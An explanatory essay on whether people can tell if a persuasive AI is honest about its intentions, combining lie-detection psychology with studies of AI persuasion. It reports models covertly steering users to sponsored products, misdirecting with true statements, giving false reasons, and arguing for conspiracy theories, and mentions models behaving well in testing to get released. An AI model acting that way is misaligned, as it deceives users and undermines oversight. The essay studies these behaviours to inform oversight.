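# Can humans reliably judge whether a persuasive AI system is honest about its intentions?

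## What judging an AI's honesty about its intentions involves

A large language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them what to buy, where to invest and how to handle an illness, and organisations assign staff to check the work that the models do on their own. Users and staff sometimes have to judge, from little more than words on a screen, whether the system is pursuing the goal it appears to pursue. An exchange in an online bookshop illustrates most of the difficulties.

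A customer asks a shop's AI assistant for a science fiction novel about first contact with aliens. The assistant shows five. It describes one in a warm paragraph, saying that thousands of readers rated it highly and that it suits the customer, who has just mentioned liking slow, thoughtful stories. The other four get a flat line each, one with a caution that the plot takes a while to start. Every statement in the five descriptions is true. The customer cannot see the system prompt, which is text that the operator (the company offering the service) places before each conversation and that the model treats as standing instructions. In it, the operator tells the assistant that a hidden tag marks one of the five books as sponsored and instructs it to sell that book.

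The customer is invented, but the instructions are close to ones used in a study. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave five leading models a system prompt that included the line "your task is to strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products" and banned any mention of sponsorship. The models rarely made claims that contradicted the catalogue. They praised the sponsored book, embellished its reputation with details that couldn't be checked against the catalogue, and hedged about competing books.

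### Three judgements that come apart

The customer could ask whether the descriptions are true, whether the assistant is trying to mislead, and what the assistant is trying to achieve. Looking up the ratings confirms that the descriptions are true. It doesn't show whether the assistant is trying to mislead, because no description states the customer's false belief that the assistant treated all five books evenhandedly and picked out the best match. Even if the customer senses a push, its purpose is still unclear. A publisher may have paid, the warehouse may have too many copies, or the model may write gushingly about whatever comes first.

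A statement can also be false without any intent to mislead. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and have produced a plausible sentence. It may have had mixed evidence but agreed with the user because of human-feedback training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kinds of answer they rate highly, which tend to include agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's belief in the supplement serves. The output is identical in all three cases. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cases differ in which explanation of the output is best supported, and that determining this requires evidence beyond the output.

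### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or dishonest. A doctor laying out the evidence for a vaccine and a swindler are both persuading. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing a person's reasoning or hiding its purpose. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, whether by a false statement or a misleading selection of true ones. A hidden objective, such as the bookshop assistant's, is a goal that shapes an AI's behaviour and that nobody has disclosed to the person dealing with it. Hidden objectives can be benign. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) gave some of their test assistants hidden incentives to serve the user's wellbeing.

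Researchers define persuasion, manipulation and deception differently. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion and deception as a kind of manipulation. Shen and colleagues reserve "persuasion" for open advocacy that a listener can weigh on its merits. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) distinguishes a persuader, who acts as though the promoted claim were true, from a deceiver, who does not. These differences are partly about labels, but they affect how to read results, since a "persuasion rate" based on the broad definition can include a good deal of manipulation.

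An AI can hide its purpose without saying anything false. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a simulated workplace in which AI agents assigned tasks on behalf of employees. Two employees had confided in private messages that they would not work with a colleague, Bob, after repeated harassment. Their agents had instructions to keep confidences, but another agent kept demanding concrete reasons for every preference. Nobody told the agents to deceive. Of the 135 agents running on openly downloadable models that tried to avoid Bob, 107 either gave a false reason or presented a true consideration as the deciding one when it wasn't. The paper calls the second tactic misdirection, and fact-checking would not catch it because the stated reason is true.

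Few existing tests check whether an AI misleads people with true statements. Shi and colleagues sort deception into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", their term for true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. Of the 50 benchmarks (standard test sets for models) they surveyed, all test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and only three address pragmatic distortion.

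The definition of deception also needs exclusions, because otherwise ordinary chatbot behavior would often count as deceptive. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude honest mistakes, clearly presented fiction, and openly declining to share something. By that standard, a bookshop's assistant can refuse to discuss how the shop ranks its books without being deceptive, but presenting a paid placement as a personal match is deceptive because it creates a false impression.

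### What "intention" can mean for a language model

Deception requires a purpose, and it is not obvious what it means for a program that picks words to have one. The word "purpose" has at least three uses in this field.

The simplest form an AI's intention can take is an instruction from the operator. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) treats the instructions in the prompt as the system's goals. It counts output as deceptive if the output communicates the opposite of what the system has available as true and a recipient who trusted it and acted on it would help fulfil those instructions. In the bookshop example, the intention is arguably the retailer's, and the model carries it out.

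Intention can also mean a goal that a model acquired in training and that nobody wrote down. The most serious safety worries involve such goals. For example, a system might behave well during testing so that its developers will release it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome.

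A model's behaviour may also follow a pattern that only looks like a goal. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect fools predators with its body, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice misleads Alice reliably, but it is probably closer to the opossum than to the poker player. A single false statement is weak evidence of a goal because it can also arise by chance. Models usually choose each word partly at random from a weighted list, so, as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out, a misleading answer can emerge even when the model's scores strongly favoured the truthful one.

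An investigator can tell these apart by changing the circumstances and watching whether the behavior changes. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. If it keeps whining at an owner who has plainly stopped believing it, the whining is more likely a learned habit. In the bookshop, an investigator could move the sponsorship tag to another book and see whether the praise moved with it. If it did, the tag would be influencing the descriptions, but the investigator still wouldn't know whether the model represents anything about the customer's beliefs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) asks for evidence that a system kept an accurate picture of the facts while misleading someone about them, and urges caution with words like "deception" until then.

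Researchers studying animals can guess their drives (food, escape, mating) and work out their beliefs from behaviour. Smith and colleagues note that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and that its apparent beliefs shift with the prompt. So experimenters nearly always use "intention" to mean an instruction. They write the goal into the system prompt and randomly assign people to a model with the goal or to a comparison group without it, so they know which conversations had a hidden purpose. They can also vary the permitted methods. For example, Akbulut and colleagues gave one version of their model a covert goal and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. Researchers can also train a goal into a model, but then they have to show that the training installed a goal rather than a reflex.

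A model instructed to deceive may only be playing a part. When Smith and colleagues cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent concealing a security breach, it replied with stage directions about its own posture, which looks more like fiction than an attempt to fool anyone. This matters less in a study of human judges, because they have the same kind of evidence, the model's text, wherever its goal came from. If people fail to detect a persuader that was instructed to deceive, there is little reason to expect them to do better against one that acquired its goal in training. If they succeed, the result is harder to generalize, because a goal acquired in training could leave different traces, or fewer.

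### How to score a judge

Suppose a judge talks to 100 honest advisers and 100 dishonest ones, and decides whether each one is honest. The hit rate is the share of dishonest advisers that the judge calls dishonest. The false alarm rate is the share of honest advisers that the judge calls dishonest.

If 100 of 200 advisers are honest and the rest are dishonest, a judge who trusts all of them is right 50% of the time without evaluating anything they say. A judge who accuses everyone also scores 50%, as does one who tosses a coin, on average. This is the chance level, and it depends on the task. For example, a random guess at which one of five books is sponsored is right only 20% of the time.

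| Judge | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Correct verdicts | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everyone | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Accuses everyone | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| Perceptive, even-handed | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 |
| Perceptive, slow to accuse | 31 | 6 | 62.5% | 1.06 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics that separates two things which a percentage of correct verdicts mixes together. Sensitivity is how well the judge can tell the two groups apart. Bias is how readily the judge gives one verdict over the other, whatever the evidence. The theory assumes that each adviser leaves some impression of dishonesty, that these impressions form a bell curve for each group, and that the judge accuses whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity is then the distance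 between the two curves:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For the even-handed judge, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so the formula gives 1.05. Rates of exactly 0 or 100% need a small correction first. A separate measure, c, describes the threshold and equals minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is zero for the even-handed judge and about 1 for the one who is slow to accuse.

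The two judges separate honest from dishonest advisers equally well, even though one catches 70 dishonest advisers and the other catches 31. The second catches fewer because that judge demands more evidence before accusing anyone, so hit rate alone doesn't show how well a judge reads people. Teaching the second judge to spot new clues would raise the hit rate, and so would making the judge more suspicious, but suspicion alone would also lead the judge to accuse more honest advisers. Truth bias is a judge's tendency to believe speakers whether or not they are honest.

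Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same separation for people who look for errors in AI output. Benk (2026) warns that a low threshold raises the risk of false accusations even where accuracy stays high. An experiment that shows people only dishonest AIs cannot measure their discernment, since a judge who accuses everyone would get a perfect score. The experimenter also chooses the even split of 100 and 100, and dishonest cases may be far less common in real life.

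### Noticing, resisting and overseeing

Noticing influence is different from resisting it. The bookshop customer might spot the sales pitch and still buy the book because it sounds good, while another customer might notice nothing and pick a different book for its cover. Salvi and colleagues therefore recorded which book people took, and separately asked them whether the recommendations had seemed biased and towards which books.

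The wording of a conversation is also a poor guide to its effect. Shen and colleagues collected 1,035 conversations between people and an AI adviser, and found that ratings from four automated schemes for detecting manipulation or persuasion did not track how far each person's belief had moved. A judge who watches for pushy language could miss the conversation that changed someone's mind the most. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the most effective manipulation works without its target fully realising how or why their judgement is shifting.

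It also matters whether the judge is a user, who deals with an AI to get something done, or an overseer, whose job is to check, approve or stop what the AI does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, place these roles in two layers, one for the task and one for its oversight, and one person can fill both. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI's help is a user, and becomes an overseer when overriding a wrong result and reporting a pattern of errors. Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring half of oversight as signal detection, which succeeds only if the relevant clues reach the overseer and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly.

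The bookshop's customer has only five descriptions to judge from. An overseer with access to the system prompt could read the instruction to sell, and one with access to a thousand conversations could compare them and see that the praise varies with the tag. This access is a large advantage. Without it, an overseer who sees only the finished conversation has the same evidence as the customer, though more people rely on the overseer's verdict.

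## How well people detect lies told by other people

An overseer who has only a finished conversation to go on is in much the same position as the volunteers who act as judges in lie-detection experiments. Psychologists have run these experiments since at least 1941. They have people tell truths and lies, usually record them, and ask strangers to say which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 published and unpublished reports of such experiments, covering 24,483 judges, and researchers still quote its figures.

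In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 speakers, who talked for just under a minute each. The judges didn't know the speakers, had no training or equipment, and decided immediately. They were right about 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They believed 61% of the truths and disbelieved 47% of the lies (47% in the abstract, 47.55% in the full text), which gives a hit rate of 47% and a false alarm rate of 39%. The average d′ was 0.24, less than a quarter of the even-handed judge's 1.05 in the earlier example.

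Bond and DePaulo found that people have some ability to tell lies from truths. Truths seemed more honest than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, a larger effect than most that social psychologists study. But an effect of that size doesn't help much in judging a single speaker. Accuracy ranged from 31% in the worst group of judges to 73% in the best, and Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional high score to chance, because results from larger samples are close to the average. Judges' suspicion did vary from study to study. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they generally disbelieved more of the truths as well.

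### Truth-default theory and the veracity effect

Judges in these experiments believed what they heard more often than they disbelieved it, even though half of it was usually false. Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory* that people normally believe what they hear without considering that it might be a lie, because most people are honest unless they have a reason not to be. Conversation would hardly work without this trust, but the same trust leaves people open to the occasional liar until something triggers suspicion. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) lists the triggers that the theory recognises. They include an apparent motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the listener's own knowledge, and a tip from someone else, and some appear long after the lie.

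Volunteers asked to judge whether someone is lying lean towards believing them, even though the question itself raises the possibility of a lie. Levine first saw this as a graduate student, in an experiment where even the volunteers he had made most suspicious remained truth-biased.

Street's rival account, ALIED (short for "adaptive lie detector"), explains the lean towards belief as a sensible guess. When people have no clues about whether a particular statement is true, they rely on what they know about statements in general, and most statements are true. If Street is right, people who learn that lies are common in some setting should become warier there, whereas Levine's account suggests they may not consider honesty until something prompts them to.

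Either way, people do better on truths than on lies, which researchers call the veracity effect, and their overall accuracy therefore depends on what they hear. If t is the share of messages that are true, then

accuracy = 0.61t + 0.47(1 − t)

| Share of true messages (t) | Calculation | Average judge | Judge who believes everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.061 + 0.423 | 48.4% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.305 + 0.235 | 54.0% | 50% |
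| 0.9 | 0.549 + 0.047 | 59.6% | 90% |

The average judge is no better at telling lies from truths in the bottom row than in the top row. Where nine statements in ten are true, that judge would score much higher by believing everyone, but would miss every lie. Out of 1,000 statements, including 100 lies, the average judge would catch 47 lies and disbelieve 351 truths, so only about 12% of the accusations would be right.

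Of the 384 groups of judges in the meta-analysis, 343 saw equal numbers of truths and lies. The 54% average accuracy therefore describes settings where half of all statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind. The formula for estimating accuracy at other proportions assumes that people would still correctly judge 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Bond and DePaulo doubt this, because people have hunches about where lying is common. Liars have such hunches too, and would do best to lie where their targets are most trusting.

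### Why demeanour is a weak guide

*I Told You So!* (2026) contrasts the worldwide belief that liars look away, fidget and seem nervous with an earlier meta-analysis of 158 possible signs of lying. Nearly three quarters of the signs had no relation to deception, and most of the others had only a weak one. Even the weak relations may not be real, because *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (2022) describes a simulation in which no cue worked but journals slightly favoured positive findings, and the resulting literature looked like the existing one. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) finds no scientific support for micro-expressions, the fleeting facial movements that supposedly reveal a hidden emotion.

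Lies are hard to detect partly because honest people can look dishonest. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, uses "demeanour" for the overall impression that a cluster of behaviours gives, such as confidence or friendliness, and argues that in a substantial number of people it doesn't match their inner state. An honest autistic person may come across as deceptive. Levine, who has no visual memory, cannot honestly give a visually detailed account of something he witnessed. People also look less honest when they have a special reason to want to be believed. Judges watching silent video believed 47% of these speakers, compared with 54% of speakers with nothing at stake, whether or not they were lying.

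People who seem incompetent are also more likely to be judged deceptive. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which pools 153 samples, reports a correlation of 0.59 between the two.

For anyone who judges an AI from text, the most useful of Bond and DePaulo's results may be the comparison between media. Judges who saw silent video averaged 50.5%, those who only heard the speaker 53.0%, and those who had both 54.0%. In experiments that compared media directly, written transcripts gave better results than silent video, and they didn't differ significantly from sound alone or from sound and picture together. A reader gives up very little by not seeing the speaker's face. (A much higher figure for listening is also in circulation. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* gives 52% accuracy for seeing only and 63% for hearing only. Those numbers match the adjusted shares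 of messages that Bond and DePaulo's judges called truthful, so they probably come from the wrong rows of a table.)

What people say is a somewhat better guide to their honesty than how they look. Honest accounts often contain more detail, because truth-tellers tend to tell everything, while liars tend to keep the story simple and leave out whatever might incriminate them. However, *I Told You So!* reports an experiment in which people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were slightly better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies.

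Language models have the same difficulty when they act as judges. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models assess 700 human statements, with and without access to the main writings behind seven theories of deception. Accuracy was 54.5% with the theories and 54.6% without them. The choice of theory mainly changed how often the models called statements true, which was 88% of the time with truth-default theory and 32% with the verifiability approach, which predicts that honest people will offer details that someone could check. Markowitz and Levine point out that the task ruled out the use of evidence and confession, the two best ways to catch a lie according to truth-default theory.

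### Professionals and "truth wizards"

Police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors hear more lies than most people, or at least have more reason to look for them. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which professionals and laypeople judged the same messages. The professionals did no better, and laypeople were slightly more accurate. Across the whole literature, professionals were 54.5% accurate and laypeople 53.3%, but adjusting for differences between the studies removed most of that gap. Professionals were also a little less willing to believe people.

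A few people could still be much better than average at detecting lies. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman looked for such people in the Wizards Project. They tested about 20,000 people and identified 50 "truth wizards", or one in 400, who could spot deception at least 80% of the time.

A search on this scale will turn up high scorers even if nobody has any talent for detecting lies. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin gets eight or more right on a ten-statement test about 5.5% of the time. Among 20,000 people guessing this way, roughly 1,100 would score that high on one test and about 60 would do it on two in a row. These figures are an illustration, not a reconstruction of the project's own tests, but Charles Bond and a colleague, Uysal, argued in 2007 that chance could explain the results O'Sullivan and Ekman had published.

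O'Sullivan replied in Science News' *Lie defectives* that the talent is specialised, with a minority of psychotherapists quick to spot lies about feelings and insightful police officers good at spotting lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagreed, using a method that estimates how much people would differ on an infinitely long test. *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), by a different Bond, Gary Bond, tested students and law enforcement staff on videotaped statements by paroled felons. Two people, both correctional officers, scored above 80% on a first assessment. A few real experts may therefore exist, but an organisation that needs overseers could hardly plan around finding them.

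### Facts, motives and questions

Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that the low scores come from an unusual situation, in which judges couldn't gather information, take their time or find out what the speaker stood to gain. Accuracy rises considerably when experimenters remove some of these limits. Sánchez and colleagues describe eight experiments by Blair and others in which people scored 57% when they had only the speaker's behaviour to judge, and 75% when they also had background information.

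In a 2013 experiment by Charles Bond and others, people who could only watch the speakers were 51% accurate at telling lies from truths. Accuracy was 76% for those who also knew each speaker's incentive to lie or tell the truth, and 97% for those who knew the incentives but didn't see the speakers. Watching the speakers made the judges less accurate, apparently because behaviour distracted them from the incentives. The 97% result depended on nearly every speaker following their incentive, whereas outside a laboratory many people have a reason to lie and don't.

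Judges can also ask questions. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, reports a complaint from Levine's team that experiments make judges passively watch for a telltale sign, whereas real interrogators talk to suspects and ask strategic questions. Levine advises interviewers to ignore demeanour and investigate before the interview. For example, an interviewer who already has a suspect's train ticket from Saturday can ask an open question about the weekend without mentioning the ticket. If a guilty suspect claims to have stayed at home, the ticket contradicts the claim. Levine also recommends checking whatever details can be checked and returning to the rest as more facts come in. However, truth-default theory holds that the wrong kind of questioning can lower accuracy.

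An opinion offers less to check, which makes it closer to an intention. In *Assessing lying about opinions*, Vrij (2026) studies a "devil's advocate" method for detecting such lies. The interviewer asks people for their opinion, then asks them to argue the opposite. People who answered honestly now have to argue for a view they don't hold, while those who lied are voicing their real opinion. The idea is that the liars' arguments will be suspiciously good.

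### How people discover lies in daily life

Sánchez and colleagues had students fill in an online form every time they thought they had caught someone lying to them face to face. Over ten weeks, 25 students reported 67 lies. They had not suspected 41 of these before discovering them. For those 41 lies, the students named 58 clues, 48 of which were unrelated to the liar's behaviour. Evidence was the most common, followed by a conflict with something the student already knew, and then information from a third person.

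In the other 26 cases, the students became suspicious first, and they did watch how people behaved. But of the 19 methods they chose as most useful, 14 involved looking for other information and only four involved behaviour. Fewer than half of all the lies came out within ten minutes.

This diary study was small, its participants were students, and nobody verified that the reported lies were lies. It also covered only discovered lies, so it left out the ones that worked. Its main finding still fits earlier research. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2002 study by Park and others, in which students recalled a lie they had once detected. Only 15% had noticed the lie when it was told, and about 40% had found out more than a week later. Many of the lies were discovered through third parties, physical evidence or unprompted confessions.

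Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, asked 70 students similar questions and found some evidence to the contrary. Even when describing lies they had caught, the students named behavioural signs more often than outside information. But they mentioned outside information much more than when explaining how lies can be detected in general, so their experience differed at least partly from their beliefs.

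Junger and colleagues also asked Dutch adults about fraud, most of it online, where people often can't see the other person's face. Of 958 people who had encountered an attempt and not fallen for it, 69% said they had recognised the fraud. Only 8% had looked for more information. They already knew the trick, which is a good defence against familiar frauds but may not help against new ones.

### A speaker with no face, no nerves and no shared history

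When the speaker is an AI, people can't see a face, but the results for transcripts suggest that this should matter less than losing any of the other aids. They also won't see an honest speaker sweat and stammer, which removes one cause of false accusations. But writing style can affect how honest a speaker seems. If people take incompetence as a sign of lying, a fluent, well-organised assistant will tend to seem honest whatever its instructions are.

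Clues in the content are less likely to work on a language model. They rely on lying being difficult, and a model can supply plenty of plausible detail without having to remember invented events. A human liar can do the same by having a model write the story. The devil's advocate method also looks doubtful, because a model can argue either side of most questions at length.

Outside facts still help people detect an AI's false claims, but they help much less when the AI misleads with a selection of true ones, as in the online bookshop's descriptions. Knowing the speaker's motive helped people most in the laboratory, and they lack that knowledge when an AI's objective is hidden. The customer can still ask who runs the assistant and how that company makes money. An AI's confession is somewhat weaker evidence than a person's, because a model trained to please may agree with an accusation whether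 or not it is true.

Evidence is mixed on whether knowing a speaker helps people detect lies. Judges who had already been exposed to a speaker scored 56%, against 52% for judges who hadn't. Yet Vrij (2004) finds no real support for the claim that people detect lies better in friends and lovers than in strangers, possibly because closeness makes them more inclined to believe. Someone who has had months of good answers from an AI assistant may develop the same trust, but the operator can change its instructions overnight without changing how it sounds. A single instruction can also give every conversation the same hidden purpose, whereas the assumption that most speakers are honest most of the time comes from experience with people, who decide separately whether to lie.

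An AI may be easier to question than a person. Unless the operator has given the model a memory, an investigator can ask it the same question in a hundred separate conversations, and it won't have access to its other answers in any of them. A detective can't do that with a suspect. But someone has to be suspicious enough to start asking, and a customer having a pleasant chat about science fiction has little reason to be.

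## How strongly AI changes minds, in experiments and in daily use

A hidden purpose does little harm if the AI can't change anyone's mind. Researchers usually measure an AI's persuasiveness by asking people for an opinion, having them chat with a model instructed to argue one side, and then asking again. A control group has a neutral chat instead, and the effect is the difference between the groups. A large effect doesn't by itself mean that the AI deceived anyone.

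### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an unusually demanding study supported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted (typically for 14 minutes) with a human or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The AI models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.1 and 4.6), all instructed to persuade by providing information.

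The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers with around 10,000 career conversations, and debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

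| Persuader | Number | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their small improvement could easily have been due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the models' average.

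When the researchers held the models to a debater's length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Without these limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of humans and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

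The fourth experiment tested whether people would give away money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and Claude raised it by about 21p. These sums are small, and it might be harder to persuade people to give larger ones.

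Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

Participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Those ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An inaccurate claim isn't necessarily a lie, so this doesn't test whether people can recognise an intention to mislead. But people who can't tell that claims are wrong lack one of the main reasons to question the intention behind them.

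### What makes a model persuasive

Claims were also central in an earlier and larger set of experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, ranging from small, openly downloadable Qwen and Llama models to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction.

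The researchers call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. This correlation across conditions doesn't explain why claims persuade. Each one may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its items.

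Training also made a large difference. The researchers built a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's drafts, and trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that scored highest. This added 2.3 points on average for the open models. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so building a chatbot that persuasive doesn't require a leading laboratory's resources. By comparison, using ten times as much computing power in a model's original training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

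The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% with the facts-and-evidence strategy and 78% with other strategies. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

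The evidence suggests that the models' inaccuracy was more a by-product of producing so many claims than the means by which they persuaded people. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones made the models more persuasive. They also told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. That test is fairly weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

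### Whether truth has an advantage

If people can sense when an argument is false, a persuader should succeed more often when arguing for something true than for something false. This difference is the truth advantage, and a large one would protect people even from an AI whose intentions they never questioned. Researchers can measure it with quiz questions but not with opinions on policy, because measuring it requires an agreed right answer.

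In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave people ten questions with two possible answers each and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the persuader had to argue for a randomly chosen answer, right or wrong. The people who chatted knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

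People got 70.2% of questions right working alone, 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer, and 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions (78.0% and 62.4%). In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points when arguing for the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 when arguing for the wrong one.

Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it was dishonest and raised it by 12.2 points when it was honest. But people working alone were wrong only 29.8% of the time, so an honest persuader had fewer answers to change than a dishonest one. In proportion, Claude's honest persuasion cut errors by 41%, while its dishonest persuasion cut right answers by 22%. For DeepSeek the figures were 34% and 23%. By this measure honest persuasion had the larger effect, although people who were wrong on their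 own were probably often guessing, and guessers are easy to persuade.

Quiz takers also became somewhat harder to mislead. Claude's success at persuading them of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further question, while its success with right answers held up. People who had once stayed confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). They showed no such change towards human persuaders. The quiz had only ten questions, and experiments with repeated advice test whether this kind of learning goes further.

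Conspiracy theories are a harder test because few people can check them from memory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. A model then argued for or against the theory. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The models had permission to lie, except where the table notes otherwise.

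| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the models that could lie were about as good at spreading a theory as at rebutting one. Still, the truth seemed to have some advantage. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When the researchers later revealed the deception and had a model correct its false claims, belief fell below its starting level.

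In the experiment with the unguarded GPT-4o, a judge who used participants' ratings to pick out the dishonest AI would have done no better than chance, and possibly worse. Participants rated the arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger than the arguments against one (4.1 compared with 3.8 out of 5), and they rated the AI arguing for the theory as more collaborative. They rated the two AIs about equally biased. The favorable ratings may have come from the choice of topic, since everyone had picked a theory they half believed and only the AI arguing against it contradicted them.

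When Costello and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the share of false claims in its case for a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell by about two thirds. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of those conversations in which the model did not really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in that group fell by 14 points.

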